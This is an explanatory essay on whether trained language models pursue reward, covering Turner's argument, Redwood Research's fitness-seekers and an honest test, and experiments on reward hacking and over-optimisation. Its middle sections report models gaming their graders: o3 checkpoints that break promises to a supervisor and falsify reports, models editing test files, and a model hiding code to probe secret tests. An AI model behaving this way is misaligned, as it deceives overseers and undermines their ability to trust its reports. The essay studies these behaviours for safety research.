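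Turner's claim is narrower than his title. He expects agents to care about reward somewhat, but not primarily, and he limits the argument to algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions without building a model of the environment. He also admits that people are awkward evidence for his view, because he thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

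### A simple algorithm can train a planner

Limiting the argument to simple algorithms protects it less than one might expect, because a simple algorithm can produce a model that plans. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, a network with no inputs learns to pull the better one. If someone then swaps the levers, the network repeats the same action even though it now pays out less often, because it learned only that action.

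The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and sees its past payouts, with the levers swapped before one round in fifty. This network can learn to change levers after a run of failures, and once trained it can do so without any further change to its weights. Each failure multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 49 and exceed 1 to 1 after five failures in a row, so the best strategy is to change levers then. The training algorithm contains no model of the levers, but the trained network may behave as if it had one and used it to get the most reward.

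So one can't infer from a simple training algorithm that the trained model won't follow reward. Language models also have a kind of memory, since they can read everything earlier in a conversation, including feedback. But the network with the levers might have learned only the rule "change after five failures", which it could follow without having payouts as a goal. The example shows that training can produce behaviour that responds to reward, but not whether such a network would, for instance, tamper with the payout counter.

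*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that people and animals learn what is valuable from reward signals but do not aim at the signals themselves. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, and a reward signal is likewise evidence of how good something is. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward signal arrives. On this view, an agent that stimulated its own reward signal would only be giving itself misleading evidence. A neural network might work differently.

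### What Turner changed his mind about

One of Turner's arguments in 2022 was that agents know nothing about reward early in training, so there are no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He no longer accepts this for language models. Their pre-training text discusses rewards, graders and score-chasing AIs, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce them. Turner also worries that a model may absorb the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and act on it. He thinks developers who wanted a model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

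By December 2025 he therefore considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He still denied that reward is by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings represent goals. He also still predicted that standard training without special encouragement would not produce a model that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to completing its task.

Many people thought Turner had already been proved wrong, because newer models often cheat on programming tasks. Turner answers that *reward hacking* covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the score with the largest number the computer can store. Turner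 considers nearly all the observed cases specification gaming. Commenting as TurnTrout on one set of results, he says the model optimises for something like passing the tests.

The distinction is useful but not always clear. If a model is asked to make a program faster and instead makes the timer return zero, it has falsified a measurement. Whether it has also tampered with its reward depends on whether the timer counts as part of the task or part of the grader.

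Experiments on tampering have so far supported Turner's view. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tried to lead a model by stages from mild gaming to rewriting its own reward function, but the model rewrote the function in well under 1% of trials. A model can also choose actions to get reward without changing the reward function, however, and Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental evidence on whether models do this.

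A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence either. If a model writes that some action will get it more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, as a means to something else or for its own sake.

### Motives close to reward

If training does favour motives of this kind, reward is only one of several things a model might pursue. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses that name for models that pursue reward or something closely tied to being selected by training. One such model might aim for a high reward on the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another might aim to make training reinforce each individual action as strongly as possible. A third might aim to be the model that the developers end up using, whatever reward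 it gets on the way.

Under the usual way of training language models, a model would behave much the same whether it pursued a high score, reinforcement of its actions, or deployment. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, whatever raises the reward also reinforces every action in the episode, and a model with high scores is more likely to be deployed. Differences appear when rewards arrive along the way and later ones count for less. Suppose a model can have 3 points now, or 1 point now and 3 at the next step, and each step of delay halves a reward's value. A model pursuing the highest total would wait, since 4 points is more than 3, but one pursuing the strongest reinforcement for its present action would take the 3 points now, since the alternative is worth only 2.5 (1 + 1.5).

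Redwood Research argues that these motives are about equally plausible because each is a single goal that works on every task. None of them needs a schemer's extra reasoning, which may weaken if it never makes a difference in training. The argument is theoretical. The essay describes its types as idealised and says it is far from certain that such models will arise.

The differences matter for detecting such models. Redwood Research suggests an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment. A model that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A model that wants to be deployed should decline, because developers who saw it maximize its reward would be unlikely to deploy it.

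Training against whatever the test caught might leave developers with the models that want deployment, and it might also teach the reward-seekers not to believe the offer. The test has a problem even before this training, because a model may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves.

The essay also describes a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would behave mostly like a reward-seeker, and might behave better if someone convinced it that users wanted something else.

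### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because models may treat it as a test. In one trial, a model took the stated preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. In another, the model sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward this.

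The team instead used *synthetic document finetuning*. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as though some claim were true, until the models treated it as background knowledge. The documents described what various parties preferred but never how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't just copy behaviour from them.

Most of the experiments concerned harmless matters of programming style. In the language Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and both give the same result. One copy of a model learned from its documents that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs for ordinary tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

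grader gap = (share of programs using comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (the same share when users prefer comprehensions and the grader prefers loops)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. If a model usually writes comprehensions regardless of what the grader rewards or users want, both shares are high and the gap is zero.

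The documents must also describe a second party's preference. In early trials they described only one party's, and models inferred what the others preferred. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and so wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model aimed only at helping its users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumed users shared it. Documents stating that users want the opposite rule out that explanation.

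The full design had four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. It also covered two more style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors. Each party's side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, and the team matched the two sides in total length so that neither got more training. To average across tasks, the team converted the shares to log-odds, since a habit already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

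### The grader gap during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages, or *checkpoints*, of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

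The comparison with the other parties does not rule out the possibility that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. That would make an existing tendency to follow the grader look larger, while a model that was indifferent between users and leadership would still show no gap between them. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with others such as longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about breaking promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises.

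The team then tested honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a programming task only by using a restricted editing tool, but to get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it.

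| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it did before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The team suspects that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which may also account for part of the fall to 9%.

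That 9% bears on Turner's argument because the leadership in this condition wanted the task completed, while the grader's criterion was honesty. The late checkpoint usually met that criterion, which comes close to preferring reward to task completion, Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimiser. The result doesn't refute his December 2025 prediction, which concerns models interfering with the reward signal itself across varied tasks. But it is evidence of the milder kind of reward-seeking, for which he had said there was no data.

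The models' written reasoning sometimes fits this interpretation. In one run, which the team chose because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers usually pass if the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. In the team's wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints discussed a grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%. Anyone who relied on written reasoning alone would probably have undercounted these actions.

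Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing the score, just as a student can know that an exam counts and still answer out of interest. Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence of pursuit, because suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

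### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version had gaps in favour of the party it was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader than with users. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before this training, and that the training worked least well on the user-pleasing version. Both points are reasonable, but the result still means that a small gap in the grader's favour isn't reliable evidence of what a model was trained to do.

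A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained, through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, to cheat by editing the files containing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions in short Python tasks rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

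Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately, so these results aren't true by definition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests. It may do this from habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards honest work, on the other hand, may never cheat. The documents in the experiment didn't mention editing test files, so the rise to 86 points suggests that the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than its particular trick.

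The change in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. Its training documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to another company's model. Random variation is also larger relative to the change. When the team finetuned a smaller model five times on the same beliefs, the share of programs with comprehensions varied by 4 to 6 points. They used an earlier version of the method and five heavily overlapping sets of documents, so the true variation is probably greater.

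The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The finetuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. A more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide its preferences.

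The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means, perhaps to avoid modification. Both follow the grader as long as it has power over them. They would probably behave differently once the grader no longer mattered, but these experiments never create that situation.

### What would it mean to pursue calibration?

Under the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly, so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model that pursued the score could apply the same reasoning to choosing questions. It would expect 0.90 from a question it was 95% sure about and 0.25 from one it was 50% sure about, so it would prefer the first even if its user needed help with the second. It would choose the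 easier reading of an ambiguous request. It might also answer "in the nineteenth century" when the user wanted a year, if the grader accepted that.

Training on a fixed list of questions never rewards a model for choosing among them. A model that had learned only to state suitable percentages therefore wouldn't be expected to favour easy questions, but one that pursued its score would. Letting trained models choose their questions could help distinguish the two, if the experimenters also accounted for any general tendency to choose easy work.

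Errors in the answer key offer another way to separate them. Suppose a model knows the right answer to a question but thinks there is an 80% chance that the key contains a popular misconception instead. If it gives the true answer, with an honest 20% chance of being marked right, it expects a reward of 0.04. If it gives the misconception and states 80%, it expects 0.64. A model in pursuit of the score would give the misconception, and its confidence would be perfectly calibrated against the key. (If such errors were common in training, ordinary reinforcement could teach the same behaviour to a model that had no notion of a key.)

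The method of opposite beliefs would also work for calibration. One copy of an RLCR model could learn that the grader rewards honest confidence while the developers want every answer stated with certainty, and another copy could learn the reverse. Experimenters would compare how often each copy claims to be certain on questions it gets right only half the time. If the copy that learned that the grader wants certainty claims it much more often, that would mean the model's honesty about its confidence depends on its beliefs about grading. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a calibration reward.

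The nearest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose models gave up on questions when deliberate errors brought a higher reward. When the reward is correctness plus log loss, giving up has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. On HotpotQA questions with all their paragraphs, a model trained on correctness alone was right 65.7% of the time, so its chance of being right was probably below that threshold on many questions. A model that skilfully pursued the log-based score would have given up on those questions and become noticeably less accurate, but the model trained on that score was still right 64.7% of the time.

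On the DeepMath problems, by contrast, this reward led the model to give up on almost all of them, as the doubled Brier penalty had. Giving up too rarely in one setting and too often in another looks more like habits that training happened to strengthen than like skilful pursuit of a score. Still, a model that pursued its score but misjudged its chances of success could have produced the same results.

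### Why a weight penalty gives a model little to pursue

A model can raise its calibration score by changing what it writes, but this doesn't affect the penalty on its weights. When an update compares several answers to the same question, the penalty is the same for each, because the same weights produced them all. Subtracting a penalty of, say, 0.3 from every score also lowers the average by 0.3, so the comparisons don't change.

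A model might still reason about keeping its weights small. But that reasoning wouldn't make any answer score better than the others, so the reward wouldn't tend to strengthen it. Turner says that losses, like reward, reshape a network without necessarily becoming its goal. A weight penalty is an especially clear case, because the model's outputs don't affect it.

Penalties on outputs are different. If developers deduct points for long answers, a model can learn to aim at brevity, or at whatever the grader counts as brevity. A reward for writing short programs works the same way. Both are simplicity criteria in a broad sense, but they measure the simplicity of the model's output.

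A weight penalty could still influence what a model pursues without becoming a goal itself. Redwood Research lists regularisation as one possible reason training might favour a single motive that works everywhere over a collection of separate habits. "Do what the grader rewards" and "do what the developers intend" are both motives of this kind. If the penalty favours general motives, it doesn't obviously favour doing what the developers intend over doing what the grader rewards.

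## Can a criterion still serve as a check once it has been trained on?

A low calibration error on fresh questions shows that a model is calibrated on such questions, even if developers trained it to be. It is much weaker evidence that the model knows its subject or has learned to be candid, because training can lower the error without improving either. Training can likewise improve a simplicity score without improving the performance on new data that developers may use the score to predict.

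### What "separable" can mean

People who ask whether a criterion is separable from a goal may be asking whether training can change the criterion without changing the goal, whether anyone can measure the goal without the criterion, or whether the criterion still predicts the goal among models trained on it.

The answer can depend on the criterion. One of Damani and colleagues' models learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Its perfect calibration then no longer indicated accuracy, but the experimenters could still measure accuracy separately.

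The easier it is to improve a model's score on a criterion without advancing the underlying goal, the less likely that score is to keep predicting the goal once the model is trained on it. A criterion whose score could improve only when the goal advanced would stay informative under any amount of training, but such criteria are rare.

### Testing finished models

Suppose developers want an *aligned* model, one with the goal they intended. They have a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model. They also have a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones.

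Out of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass. Half of the 180 passing models are therefore aligned, compared with a tenth of all models. Since 18% of models pass, developers who try new ideas until a model passes need about 5.6 training runs on average.

Suppose instead that they change the training objective to penalize failing the test, and that the test is easy to satisfy. A small change to the weights can then make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Gradient training would probably make that small change instead of giving the model a different goal. If it did so every time, all 1,000 models would pass but only 10% would be aligned.

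The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about how gradient training would behave. The same reasoning applies to people. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence into French, those who succeed will mostly be French speakers. But if you first put up a poster offering a large prize for the translation, people who speak no French will look it up on their phones.

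Selection can't make up for a poor test when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of the passing models are aligned.

### When training ideas fail together

The calculation treats each training run as an independent draw, but the ideas on the list may all come from the same research community and share the same mistakes. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep training until a model passes the test will eventually get one either way, but it will be aligned only if the ideas work. The chance that it is aligned is therefore 10%, the same as without the test.

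The chance that a passing model is aligned still depends on how many models failed before it. It is 50% if the first model passes, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two. Developers who ignored the failures would badly overestimate this chance.

Selection therefore helps most when some ideas work and others don't. In that case, developers can also use the results to identify the bad ideas and drop them, which is more efficient than drawing from the same list again.

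This more efficient search is also closer to training, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score rather than a bare pass. With enough rounds, they can overfit to the test, although the Kaggle contests showed little sign of this.

### When training on the test gives better odds

Keeping the test out of training isn't always best. Bayes' rule can be written as

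odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it may also produce more aligned models. These are some possible results:

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio | Aligned among passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
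| Training, goals unchanged | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, goals somewhat better | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Training, goals much better | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Light training | 20% | 5 | 56% |

In the fourth row, the test is useless as a check, yet the developers have the best chance of an aligned model. This might happen if they trained on the test early, while the model was too weak to fake a pass, and if the goals it learned at that stage lasted. Both conditions are speculative.

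Cost also matters, because a single run without training on the test has only an 18% chance of producing a model that passes. Developers who could afford just one run might therefore prefer to use whatever guidance the test could give during training.

For some tests, passing becomes evidence against alignment once developers train on them. If developers penalise a model for admitting mistakes, for example, a mostly aligned model that reports its small errors does worse than a misaligned model that hides them.

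Training and testing are also less separate than the example suggests. Ordinary training objectives already reward many things that correlate with good behaviour. For example, human raters favour answers that seem honest, so a test for honesty may overlap with the training objective even if nobody deliberately included the test in it.

### Picking the highest score

Choosing the highest score is riskier than accepting anything above a fixed pass mark. *Best-of-n sampling* is a common way to choose the highest score. A language model writes n answers to a question, a *reward model* (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user sees only the top one.

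Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The scores of right answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers have a lower mean, 0, but a wider spread, 1.5. The effect of a pass mark then depends on its height:

| Pass mark | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 66% |
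| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 7% |

With a pass mark of 1, the accepted answer has a 66% chance of being right however many attempts it takes. Best-of-n has no fixed pass mark, and the winning score rises with n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proves that with bell-shaped scores like these, accuracy improves at first and then falls towards zero as n grows. If the right answers' scores had the wider spread, accuracy would rise towards 100%. The paper's formula puts the turning point in this example at about seven answers, though it is offered only as a rough scale.

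Selection can also damage calibration directly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that best-of-n can do this even when the scores contain no random error. Suppose a model gives the same answer five times with confidences of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average confidence is correct, but if the score rises with stated confidence, best-of-n always selects the answer stated with 90% confidence.

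### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a proxy before performance on the real goal gets worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by preference, and they trained much smaller *proxy* reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

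They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d. It is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for a thousand answers. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
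- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

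If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2, or about 147 answers per question. It would lose the whole gain at about 24 million answers per question.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. However, the curve describes averages, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 answers, the best was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

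Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

These results don't show that selection is safer than training. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain, but the two methods had similar gold scores at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The case for testing finished models relies on a fixed pass mark and few attempts. If 18% of models pass a test, keeping one that passes corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.7, however many runs it takes to get one.

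Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even a small change can lead a model to behaviour that the proxy overrates if the original model is already close to it, while a large change may be harmless if the proxy stays accurate along the way.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d, the form that fits best-of-n, had a similar error, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning curve.

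In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the pattern in reinforcement learning with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model checks for each answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a different set of medical questions, and both that judge and a stronger one from another company scored the answers. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

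Stronger selection on a proxy doesn't always lower the true reward, though. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly general assumptions that as best-of-n selection gets stronger, the true reward has at most one turning point. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For instance, a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm.

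Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising further than the data supports adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

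Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both forms imply that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns. If the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. They tested the rule on best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled answers, but have not yet tested it by training a language model.

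Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to improve in a proxy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy needs to be accurate among the best answers, because optimisation concentrates there. A reward model that reliably tells terrible answers from decent ones could have excellent average accuracy and still be bad at judging which of two good answers is better.

### Slowing the decline

Developers often penalise distance from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The model ended up at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

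Another option is to collect new preferences during training and retrain the reward model on them. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up across rounds, k rounds of retraining raise the final gold score by βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

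Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same few criteria. With about half of the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric. On medical questions, it was 30.1%, compared with 28.2%. The method reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric.

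The training score would not have revealed the difference. On the medical training questions, it was 98.0% with the full rubric and 97.6% with half of it, so the model that the stronger judge preferred scored slightly lower.

### Keeping an independent measure

Wahi gives an example of an independent measure exposing a false improvement. An automatic process rewrote the instructions for a language model that looked for defects. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

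A second measure is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the developers with the 90% test add an equally good one whose errors are independent of the first test's. Of 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass both, so 90% of those passing are aligned, up from 50% with one test. The developers now need about 11 training runs per pass instead of 5.6. If the second test always made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 50%. Several weak tests can also be useful together. When 1% of models are aligned and each test is only twice as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one, passing seven independent tests is enough to make a model more likely aligned than not.

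An independent check is hard to achieve. Scoring the same answers with another formula may not help, since the model that answered wrongly with zero confidence also had a perfect Brier score. New questions remove the effect of lucky guesses on the old ones, but they don't remove errors caused by a faulty source that supplies both answer keys.

A different judge may share some of the first judge's biases or have weaknesses of its own. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge's errors might change with the model's style, so the team also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly counted as satisfied and how the answers had changed. They found signs of template-like shortcuts. In experiments from July 2026, a held-out measure sometimes became less reliable when developers trained on a different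 measure, so leaving a measure out of the objective is not enough to keep it reliable.

The best measure for training may not be the best one for checking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This can happen if the accurate model gives almost the same score to most of the language model's answers, so training has little to reinforce. Cost can be another reason to use two measures. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about twenty times as much as the training judge, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every training answer.

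Developers can also train a separate component on the criterion, such as a classifier that estimates whether another model's answers are right. Training for calibration then changes only the classifier, so it can't teach the answering model to give wrong answers on purpose. Developers still need to check the classifier's calibration on fresh questions, and they may have to refit the classifier whenever they retrain the answering model.

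A held-out measure also loses some of its independence each time developers act on it. Yang and colleagues' schedule has thirty checks over 600 steps. If a developer kept the version that the stronger judge scored highest, part of that score would probably be luck. This is a much milder use of the judge than training on it at every step, but the developer would need new questions, and preferably another judge, to estimate the chosen version's quality without bias.
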